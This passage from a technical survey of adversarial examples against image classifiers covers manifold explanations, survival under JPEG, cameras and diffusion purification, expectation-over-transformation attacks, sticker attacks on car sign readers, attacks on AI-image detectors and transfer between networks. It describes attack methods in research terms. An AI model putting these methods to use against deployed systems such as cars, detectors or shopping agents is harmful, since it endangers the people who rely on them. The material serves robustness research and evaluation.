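| 25% | 2 times as large | 4 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |

The linear classifier explains both columns. A random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions contains, on average, a quarter of the squared length of w, so ρ is 0.25 and the L2 perturbation must be 1/√ρ = 2 times as long. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker who can change only a quarter of the pixel values can use only about a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights, and so needs four times the budget.

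The earlier result on random noise is a special case of the L2 rule. A single random direction is a subspace with d = 1, so the perturbation has to be √n times as long as the shortest one, as Fawzi and colleagues found.

With a fixed budget, success fell substantially only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions, or about 15,000 values in an ImageNet image. This threshold is higher for smaller budgets because ε and d/n enter the formula together. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on a tenth of the values is about as effective as 0.8/255 on all of them, and an ordinary network can fail under very small budgets.

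Godfrey and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success for the attack, including images the network already got wrong. Their ResNet-50 classified 72.84% of clean validation images correctly, so the attack's success rate starts at about 27% with no perturbation. The scaling law also broke down somewhat when the perturbation was limited by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

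The subspaces were random, and an attacker who can choose the subspace does far better. One dimension is enough if it is the direction of w, because ρ is then 1. Projecting an existing perturbation is a much harsher test than searching for a new one within the subspace. In a random subspace with 10% of the dimensions, a projected L2 perturbation flips a linear classifier's prediction only if the original was at least about ten times as long as the shortest one that works in the full space, whereas a new perturbation needs to be only 3.2 times as long.

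### On and off the image manifold

Photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which look like coloured static. Many researchers assume that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An on-manifold perturbation moves an image along this surface to another plausible picture, perhaps one with a slightly different shape or colour. An off-manifold perturbation moves the image away from the surface.

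Whether adversarial examples are avoidable may depend on how images are distributed in the space of possible pixel values. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes one proof that they are inevitable, even for perfect classifiers, if images are spread widely enough through that space, and another that they are not inevitable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region.

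Tanay and Griffin's explanation, introduced earlier, is that the decision boundary can run close alongside the manifold. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, they show that tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make a linear classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without reducing its accuracy. A small example shows how. Suppose all the images lie on a line, so that their second coordinate is always zero, and the classifier computes

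score = x₁ + t × x₂.

Changing t does not affect accuracy, because x₂ is zero for every real image. But the boundary tilts as t grows, and its distance from an image at (1, 0) is 1/√(1 + t²), which falls from 1 at t = 0 to about 0.1 at t = 10. At t = 10, only 1/101 of the squared length of w lies along the line of real images, so ρ is about 1%. Projecting the shortest perturbation onto that line removes 99% of its effect, and an attack that stays on the line has to be ten times as long.

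If the wrong prediction disappears after projection onto the manifold, the attack may have been off-manifold, meaning that it depended on directions in which photographs don't vary. But a low survival rate fits any direction with a small ρ, and most directions have a small ρ when the manifold has few dimensions. When ρ is 1%, for example, even an attack that goes to fifty times the shortest distance fails after projection.

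### More perpendicular than chance?

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) focus on codimension, the difference between the dimension of the input space and that of the data manifold. They argue that a network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify many points near it, and that each extra dimension of the input space gives an attacker another direction in which to move an input off the manifold.

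The experiment used two concentric circles, one for each class, placed in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the share expected for random perturbations, calculated from the geometry.

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random perturbations within 10° |
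|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In the smaller spaces, the adversarial perturbations clearly favour directions off the circle. At codimension 500, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the circle, and the adversarial perturbations are slightly less perpendicular than random ones. The manifold of real images also has a very high codimension, so a perturbation can be nearly perpendicular to it even if the attack doesn't favour such directions.

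The same caution applies to a test by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They generated letters from A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. A program made every image, so the manifold was known exactly. They projected each adversarial example onto the manifold by searching for the transformation that produced the nearest image. This almost always recovered the original image, because the perturbations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

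A classifier shown the original picture would give its original answer, so almost no wrong predictions would survive this projection. But each image had 784 values and the manifold had only a handful of dimensions, so random noise would probably have projected back to the original too. Stutz and colleagues also fixed the typeface and the letter at their true values during the search, so the projection could not have returned a different letter. Someone defending a real classifier would not know the true letter.

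Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared their results with random perturbations. They approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They made small changes to the code to find the directions in which the manifold runs near each image. They then ran L2 PGD until the prediction changed and projected the perturbation onto those directions.

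They also ran new attacks confined to the manifold. Their measurements can be used to check the linear rules. Under those rules, ρ should equal both the share of the perturbation's squared length on the manifold and the share of its effect on the scores, and the new attack should need 1/√ρ times the usual length. The table includes MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
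|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length on the manifold, random perturbation | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Squared length on the manifold, adversarial perturbation | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Effect on the scores from the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an on-manifold attack, predicted | 3.7 times | 5.6 times | 5.5 times |
| Length of an on-manifold attack, measured | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

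The predictions are close, which fits Shamir and colleagues' remark that a network is almost linear within such a short distance of an image. Attacks confined to off-manifold directions were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, as the rule also predicts.

For CIFAR-10, ρ is about 0.03. A perturbation would have to go about 31 times the distance to the boundary before its projection onto the manifold could flip the prediction. These attacks stopped as soon as they crossed the boundary, so almost none of the wrong predictions should survive projection.

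But comparing the first two rows only weakly supports the idea that networks are especially vulnerable off the manifold. The adversarial perturbation was more perpendicular to the manifold than a random one only on CIFAR-10. The off-manifold part accounts for nearly all of the perturbation's effect mainly because it contains nearly all the dimensions.

Shamir and colleagues propose a more specific account of training, in which the decision boundary first moves close to the manifold, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary. They observed this process on artificial data with two or three dimensions. On CIFAR-10 they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

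### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing the codes from which a generative network produces images, instead of the pixels. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. One perturbation removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and another removed the collar of a pullover, while ordinary perturbations of the same images looked like noise.

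In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, on-manifold changes to a picture of an aeroplane shortened its wings and coloured it like a bird. A large enough change of this kind can turn one class into another, which makes the new prediction correct. Stutz and colleagues tried to prevent this by learning a separate manifold for each class.

They argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors of generalisation, meaning failures on plausible new images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion on an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They proved that, for any classifier, the error rate on this dataset is related to the average distance to the nearest error. Even a small test error rate was enough to put an error close to a typical point.

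Their data lay on two concentric 499-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space. This leaves only one direction off the manifold, so the result shows that on-manifold adversarial examples can arise, but not that they are common among photographs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also point out that there were too few training points to cover the spheres well.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that adversarial examples lay closer to their projections onto the image manifold when the network had trained on adversarial images, and closer still when the training attack was stronger. The paper suggests that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. The wrong prediction may therefore survive projection more often in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one, even though the former is harder to fool.

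Salvatore and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions in the region that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available, while real photographs of a class had about 10 or 20, depending on the method. A region with so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, including pictures of dogs and trucks.

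Each point in this region started as random noise, which was changed until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 90%. The noise varies in every dimension, so if only a small change is needed, the resulting points will too. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly confirm that a "cat" prediction is never far from the starting noise, which is still the property an attacker needs. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, but even in the most robust networks, the dimension of these regions was far from that of natural images.

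### Nobody has the exact manifold

All the tests on real photographs depend on an approximate manifold. Shamir and colleagues write that there is no known way to find an exact one. On CIFAR-10, their autoencoder's reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, so the error in locating the manifold was about 26 times the size of an adversarial perturbation (about 0.30). They also define a perturbation's effect as the change from the reconstruction's scores, not the original image's. The autoencoder may estimate the manifold's directions more accurately than its position, but the experiment can't show how much more.

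The choice of approximation can also change the result. For handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues used the 50 nearest training images. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), the attacker uses resizing or fewer colour levels to remove the parts of a perturbation that are unlikely to fool other classifiers. Resizing to 100 pixels left about 35% of the squared length of Jetley and colleagues' perturbations, while Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder left about 3% on ImageNet. The networks and attacks differed, but the same perturbation could easily count as partly on-manifold by one method and almost entirely off-manifold by another.

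Learned manifolds can go wrong in less obvious ways. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) train networks on attacks that are penalised for leaving their class's manifold. They define this manifold in the network's internal features instead of in pixels, and use a small generator to represent it for each class. The generator turns a random code into a feature vector, and training minimises the average squared distance between its output and the features of real images.

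In the printed formula, the code and the image are drawn independently. The generator therefore gets no information about which image to match, and its best output is the average feature vector of the class, whatever the code. The "manifold" would shrink to a single point, and the penalty would measure distance from the class average. The software may pair codes with images in a way the formula omits. The method could improve robustness either way, but a perturbation might move an image far from the generator's "manifold" and still leave it plausible.

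## Does the wrong prediction survive compression, cameras and image cleaning?

Ordinary processing can have roughly the same effect as projecting an attacked photograph onto the manifold of natural images, which nobody can do exactly. Websites compress uploads, cameras blur fine detail, and some defences pass every image through a network that has learned what photographs look like. Researchers have tested adversarial examples against all three, usually by making the examples first and processing them afterwards. An attacker who accounts for the processing when making the examples often does far better.

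### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of processing with the destruction rate. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the classifier gives image x the class y, and 0 otherwise. For images x with true class y, adversarial versions x′ and a further change T, Kurakin and colleagues define it as

d = Σ C(x, y) × (1 − C(x′, y)) × C(T(x′), y) ÷ Σ C(x, y) × (1 − C(x′, y)),

where both sums run over all the images. The lower sum counts the successful adversarial examples, and the upper sum counts those that the classifier gets right again after the change.

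The survival rate is one minus the destruction rate, so an image that moves from one wrong class to another still counts as surviving. In the earlier example, 200 of the 800 successfully attacked images returned to the true class, so the destruction rate was 25%.

### Printed and photographed

To test the effect of a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the photos. They held the phone roughly square to the page but did not otherwise control the angle, lighting or distance. The classifier was Inception v3, and they did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

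They ran each attack on 102 random images and on 102 selected images, for which the network classified the clean version correctly and the adversarial version wrongly with high confidence. The last column below gives the error rate on photographs of the clean versions, which is the baseline for judging how often the wrong predictions survive.

| Attack and budget | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, selected images | Clean versions misclassified, selected images |
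|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16/255 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 11.1% |
| Basic iterative method, 16/255 | 40.4% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Basic iterative method, 2/255 | 71.7% | 80.8% | 6.1% |
| Iterative, least likely class, 16/255 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| Iterative, least likely class, 2/255 | 82.1% | 93.1% | 7.8% |

Most of the FGSM images at 16/255 remained misclassified, but few of the images aimed at the least likely class did. In the last row, 6.9% of the adversarial photographs were still misclassified, compared with 7.8% of the clean ones, so there is no sign that the attack still had any effect. FGSM at the same small budget still had an effect, with 50.5% of its photographs misclassified against a baseline of 11.1%. Each rate for random images covers only the successful attacks among 102 images, so a difference of ten points could be due to chance.

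Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative attacks fared worse because their perturbations are subtler. Unlike FGSM, an iterative attack changes some pixel values by much less than the budget allows, and the resulting pattern can depend on exact values that a camera doesn't reproduce.

The selected images fit this explanation. With FGSM, confident mistakes were harder to undo than average ones, as expected if they lie further past the decision boundary. The iterative attacks lost more of their confident mistakes than of their average ones, apparently because that confidence came from details that printing and photography erase. The selected images may also have been easier to classify, which would explain part of the difference. High confidence on the original file therefore doesn't guarantee that the wrong prediction will survive.

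### What blur and compression remove

Printing and photographing an image changes many things at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also tested simpler changes one at a time, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and less than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples, but no change destroyed all of them.

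Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Brightening adds the same amount to the clean and adversarial images, so the perturbation, which is the difference between them, doesn't change. Blurring replaces each pixel value with an average of its neighbours. Changes of +8, −8 and +8 to three neighbouring pixels average +2.7, while three changes of +8 average +8. Blurring therefore weakens a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel much more than a smooth one.

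JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. Suppose the step size is 10 and a pattern has a strength of 20 in the clean image. A perturbation that raises the strength to 23 disappears, because 23 rounds back to 20. One that raises it to 26 grows, because 26 rounds to 30. JPEG can therefore erase a small perturbation and leave a larger one nearly intact.

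*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that recovery depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. They used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an ImageNet network that classified 58% of clean images correctly, and then compressed the images at quality 75 out of 100.

| FGSM budget | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
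| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget and about 16% at the largest, where the perturbation was still barely visible.

The reason for trying JPEG compression was geometric. ImageNet photographs were already JPEG files, so they all lie in the set of images that JPEG can produce, and a perturbation probably moves an image out of that set. Compressing the image again should roughly project it back. But the set also contains many images that are not natural photographs, including compressed adversarial examples.

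To test whether the direction of JPEG's changes mattered, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that compression made to each adversarial image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. For perturbations of size 1/255, accuracy was then 7%, compared with 48% for real compression and 23% for no processing. So JPEG's benefit doesn't come just from adding noise of that size. They gave no figure for clean images with shuffled changes, so some of the drop from 23% to 7% may be damage from the noise.

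Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They predicted what share of the wave patterns in each attacked image JPEG would round back to their clean strengths. A higher share went with more correct answers, but the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.26 on the two tasks. Rounding explains part of JPEG's effect, but probably not most of it.

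### Smoothing, cropping and quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* compared JPEG with four other ways to process images before classification. Bit-depth reduction cut each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. Cropping averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops. Total variation minimisation kept a random half of the pixels and rebuilt the smoothest image consistent with them. Quilting rebuilt the image from small patches of clean photographs, so none of its pixels came from the attacked image.

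The attacker had the weights of the ResNet-50 classifier but did not know about the processing. Averaging over crops gave the right answer for 40% to 60% of adversarial images, and total variation minimisation and quilting did so for 30% to 40%. Without processing, the classifier was right on 76% of clean images. Retraining the network on processed images made all five methods much more effective, as long as the attacker still used the original network.

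The advantage shrank when the attacker had access to the retrained network. The table shows accuracy with quilting, for perturbations that averaged about 6% of the image's length. These perturbations are far larger than DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack needs to cross the decision boundary, so the attacks did not fail merely because they stopped early.

| Attack | Made on the original network | Made on the retrained network |
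|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 65.45% | 39.55% |
| Basic iterative method | 65.59% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.11% | 30.51% |

About half of the accuracy under the three stronger attacks depended on the attacker using the wrong network. Even in the right-hand column, the attacker knew nothing about the quilting. JPEG compression and the reduction to 3 bits were weak defences in this setting.

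Unadapted attacks don't always fail, either. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (August 2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated images in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. These detectors reconstruct each image with an image generator's autoencoder. The autoencoder usually reproduces generated images more accurately than real photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. The attack perturbs fakes to increase that error.

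Demchenko and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photograph, so guessing scores 0.5. Perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255 were generally enough to push the score to 0.5 or below. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression did not, because it also made unattacked fakes harder to distinguish from real photographs. The attack generally still worked after compression or blur, although the researchers had not designed it to withstand either.

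### Optimising for the camera

An attacker who expects processing can include it in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method for this called expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of raising the network's confidence in the target class k for a single image, EOT looks for the x′ that maximises

the average over random t of [ log P(k | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x) ].

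Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation with added noise, P is the network's confidence, and λ sets the penalty for visible changes. At each step the attacker draws some transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the image along the average gradient.

A linear classifier shows why averaging the gradient over transformations works. Suppose the camera records the image either unchanged or shifted by one pixel, with equal probability. Each pixel is then multiplied by its own weight half the time and by its neighbour's weight the other half. If the two weights are +0.02 and −0.02, they average zero, and changing that pixel has no effect on the average score. If both are +0.02, the change has the same effect with or without the shift. Averaging the gradient therefore favours patterns that survive the shift over those that depend on exact alignment. The averaged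 weights have a smaller total magnitude, so the perturbation has to be larger. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

In "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", Athalye et al. attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For flat images, they simulated printing and photography without making any prints. For solid objects, they perturbed the surface colours and simulated views from many angles. They then 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each.

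| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 coloured 3D models, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, photographed | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, photographed | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified the unperturbed turtle and baseball correctly every time. The baseball had a survival rate of 90% but a same-label survival rate of 59%. The destruction rate alone would not show this difference. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

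These attacks succeeded much more often than those of Kurakin and colleagues, which mostly failed against the same type of network when aimed at a specific class. But the perturbations are not comparable in size, and some of Athalye and colleagues' were noticeable.

EOT also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work outside the range of transformations it was prepared for. Lin and colleagues prepared perturbations for JPEG qualities between 60 and 95 and tested them at quality 20 on a model that answers questions about text in photographs. The model scored 66.9%. When they also tried a perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 and kept the worst result for each image, the score fell to 57.1%. The first test had made JPEG at quality 20 look safer than it was because its perturbations were prepared for higher qualities.

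### Traffic signs and commercial cars

An attack on a car's sign-reading system faces more obstacles, because the camera moves and the software combines many frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially designed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results extend to other cars. They tried three published attacks that use stickers to make a system miss a sign on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

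The researchers designed the stickers on two publicly available networks because the cars' own software was secret. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in sunshine. Of 30 combinations of attack, source network, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for unfamiliar networks.

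One obstacle was that three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second and kept it there for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there were 20 such moments, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the sign would stay hidden in only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of drives. Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with memory included, and some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't real, because one false detection is enough.

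Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled twice had it. The stickers also had to fool networks that the researchers had never seen. These stickers rarely work on these cars overall, although their success rate was 100% on the vulnerable car. The low overall rate is little evidence of what an attacker could do after studying one car closely.

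### Cleaning an image by adding noise

Cameras and JPEG remove perturbations by accident. Adversarial purification tries to remove them on purpose, by using a generative model to turn each input into a more natural image before classification. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a diffusion model. Such a model learns to produce photographs by removing noise one step at a time. DiffPure works as follows:

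1. Shrink the contrast of the incoming image x′ slightly and add Gaussian noise z, which gives √α × x′ + √(1 − α) × z. The number α is 1 for no noise and close to 0 for almost pure noise.
2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero. Each step removes some noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With α = 0.9, for example, the picture keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 is about 0.06. The noise is then about five times as large as the perturbation and should largely mask it, while the outline of a cat is still visible. The diffusion model then fills in the lost detail, which it has learned to do from clean photographs.

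The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object, or the model may generate a different one. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as noise increases. The proof does not establish how much difference remains when the noise is low enough to preserve the object.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure achieved a reported robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

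Their own experiments already gave reasons for caution. When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, clean accuracy barely changed, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. The ordinary version, which kept the randomness, scored 81.40% against a weaker attack that used approximate gradients. The result depended heavily on how well the attack worked against a long, random process.

### Why the first figures fell

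An attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, including every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recalculates them instead. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, notes that the gradients from this method are inexact and can make robust accuracy look too high.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the early tests and recommended more reliable ones. Two later papers attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using exact gradients and averaging over the random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) measured a robust accuracy of 55.96% instead of 70.64%. For GDMP, a similar purifier, the figure fell from 90.10% to 40.97%. *ADBM* (2024) used more steps and more noise samples, and reduced DiffPure's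 robust accuracy to 45.83%, less than two points above the leaderboard figure for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blur and JPEG barely change a clean image, so an attacker can ignore them when computing the gradient. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images a lot, so ignoring them can point the attacker in the wrong direction. This is another form of the hidden gradient discussed earlier.

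*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how large the resulting error can be. An attack on a diffusion purifier that used a separate network to approximate the gradient left accuracy at 69%. A second attack, which ran for two days on two large processors, reduced it to an average of 28.1%. That figure covers only images that the system classified correctly before the attack. The system got 70.7% of clean images right, so its accuracy over all images under this attack was 19.9%.

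Most tests also purify each adversarial example only once, although purification is random and an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until it succeeds. If an image fools the system in 20% of attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both argue that single tests understate this risk. A defender could take a majority vote over many purified copies, but this requires more computation per image.

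Kassis and colleagues also dispute that purification projects an image onto the natural manifold. They argue that an attack through the full system mainly steers the diffusion model into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. A low-frequency version of their attack is harder for a denoiser to remove. In tests reported by *TARO* (2026), it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers. This result is not comparable with the figures at 8/255, because the attack limits visible change with a perceptual similarity measure instead of a norm. *TARO* proposes a purifier that kept substantially higher accuracy.

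### What an unadapted attack measures

In all these results, the survival rate of an unadapted attack measures how fragile that attack is, not how safe the processed system is. If h is the processing and f is the classifier, the full system computes f(h(x)). An unadapted attacker looks for a perturbation that fools f and then tries it on f(h(x)). That perturbation may not be the worst one for the full system, so accuracy under this attack can be far above the true robust accuracy.

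In November 2026, Lin and colleagues published a direct comparison using a shopping agent, a program that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. The attacker perturbs the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The table gives the agent's share of correct choices on 60 pages when the attacker knows its model but not the processing, and when the attacker knows both.

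| Processing | Attacker does not know the processing | Attacker knows the processing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The first attacker was already demanding, since some of the perturbations were built to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur. An attacker who knew the exact processing still removed most of the protection that JPEG and noise provided. The diffusion purifiers kept much more of their protection, and the noisier one lost only about eight points, so purification can provide real protection. But with 60 pages the margins of error are around ten points, and a better attack through the purifier could lower the right-hand figures, as happened with DiffPure.

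Unadapted tests are still common. For example, *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests a purifier on ImageNet with AutoAttack aimed at the classifier alone, and reports 65.6% robust accuracy, compared with 69.0% on clean images. But the paper is mainly about perturbations that people add to their own pictures to stop AI systems from editing them. Once such a picture is online, its owner can't adapt the perturbation to a purifier that someone applies later, so the owner needs to know how easily a purifier removes a fixed perturbation.

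## Does another classifier make the same mistake?

People who perturb their pictures before posting them don't know which purifier or classifier will later process the images. Similarly, many attackers have no access to the network they want to fool, so they make adversarial examples on their own source model and hope the examples transfer, meaning that the receiving model misclassifies them too.

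### "Also wrong" is weaker than "wrong in the same way"

Write F for the source model, G for the receiving model, y for an image's true class and x′ for an adversarial example that fools F. If the attack was targeted, k is the class the attacker wanted. Three rates are in use:

- The untargeted transfer rate is the share of examples with G(x′) ≠ y.
- The same-label survival rate is the share with G(x′) = F(x′).
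- The matching rate is the share with G(x′) = k. The term comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, who divide by all the adversarial images made on F, including any that missed the target there.

The target is never the true class, so every match is also an error. The matching rate therefore can't exceed the error rate on the same images, but it can be far lower. Suppose the target is "sea lion" for 100 photographs, and the receiving model labels 4 of them "sea lion", gives 60 another wrong label, and labels 36 correctly. The untargeted transfer rate is 64% and the matching rate is 4%.

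The two rates can also rank attacks in opposite orders. Inkawhich and colleagues made targeted examples on one ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, and tried them on another, VGG-19. One version of their attack caused errors on 91.9% of images and produced the target class on 21.7%. Another caused errors on only 81.2% but produced the target class on 29.0%.

### Five networks and 100 photographs

Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks in 2013, but only on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with three ResNets (of 50, 101 and 152 layers), GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they manually chose a target class far in meaning from the true class, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

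The table gives the size of each perturbation as its root-mean-square change on the 0–255 scale. This is the perturbation's L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Each range covers the receiving networks, none of which the attacker had used to make the images.

| Attack | Typical change per value | Receiving network wrong | Receiving network gives the target |
|---|---|---|---|
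| Random noise | 24 | 14–33% | 0% |
| Untargeted, one source | 23 | 61–95% | no target |
| Targeted, one source | 23 | not listed | 0–4% |
| Targeted, one source, larger | 31 | not listed | 0–5% |
| Untargeted, four sources | 17 | 94–100% | no target |
| Targeted, four sources | 30 | not listed | 11–46% |

Untargeted examples made with a single source model usually caused errors in other classifiers too, but targeted examples almost never made them predict the target label. At this perturbation size, noise alone made GoogLeNet misclassify a third of the images, though never as the target class, so some of the untargeted errors come from damage to the picture.

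Liu and colleagues' remedy was to attack four networks together and test the result on the fifth. If Pᵢ(k | x′) is network i's confidence in the target, the attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

−log( ¼P₁(k | x′) + ¼P₂(k | x′) + ¼P₃(k | x′) + ¼P₄(k | x′) ).

A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network raises only one of the four terms, so the search favours patterns that work on several. The perturbations were larger than in the first targeted test, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because single-source attacks of about the same size still matched at most 5% of the time. The untargeted version worked almost every time with smaller perturbations than before.

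The matching rate was 38% to 46% when the receiving model was a ResNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. For each ResNet, two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets, which probably raised the rate.

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose networks, training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged the returned labels by eye. Of 100 targeted images made on VGG-16, 57 received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2 received labels close to the target. For images made on four networks, the figures were 76 and 18. One image of a pug with the target "sea lion" received the labels "sea seal" and "ocean".

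### Far enough to cross both boundaries

Liu and colleagues also made much smaller untargeted perturbations, with a typical change between 1.2 and 1.6. These still fooled the source model every time, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Waseda and colleagues found that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 also hardly transferred, even to a copy of the source model saved after 80 of its 100 rounds of training.

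Both attacks stop just past the source model's decision boundary, and the receiving model's boundary is in a slightly different place. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the gap on handwritten digits. Moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the source model's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was on average 0.32 away from it. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had been adversarially trained.

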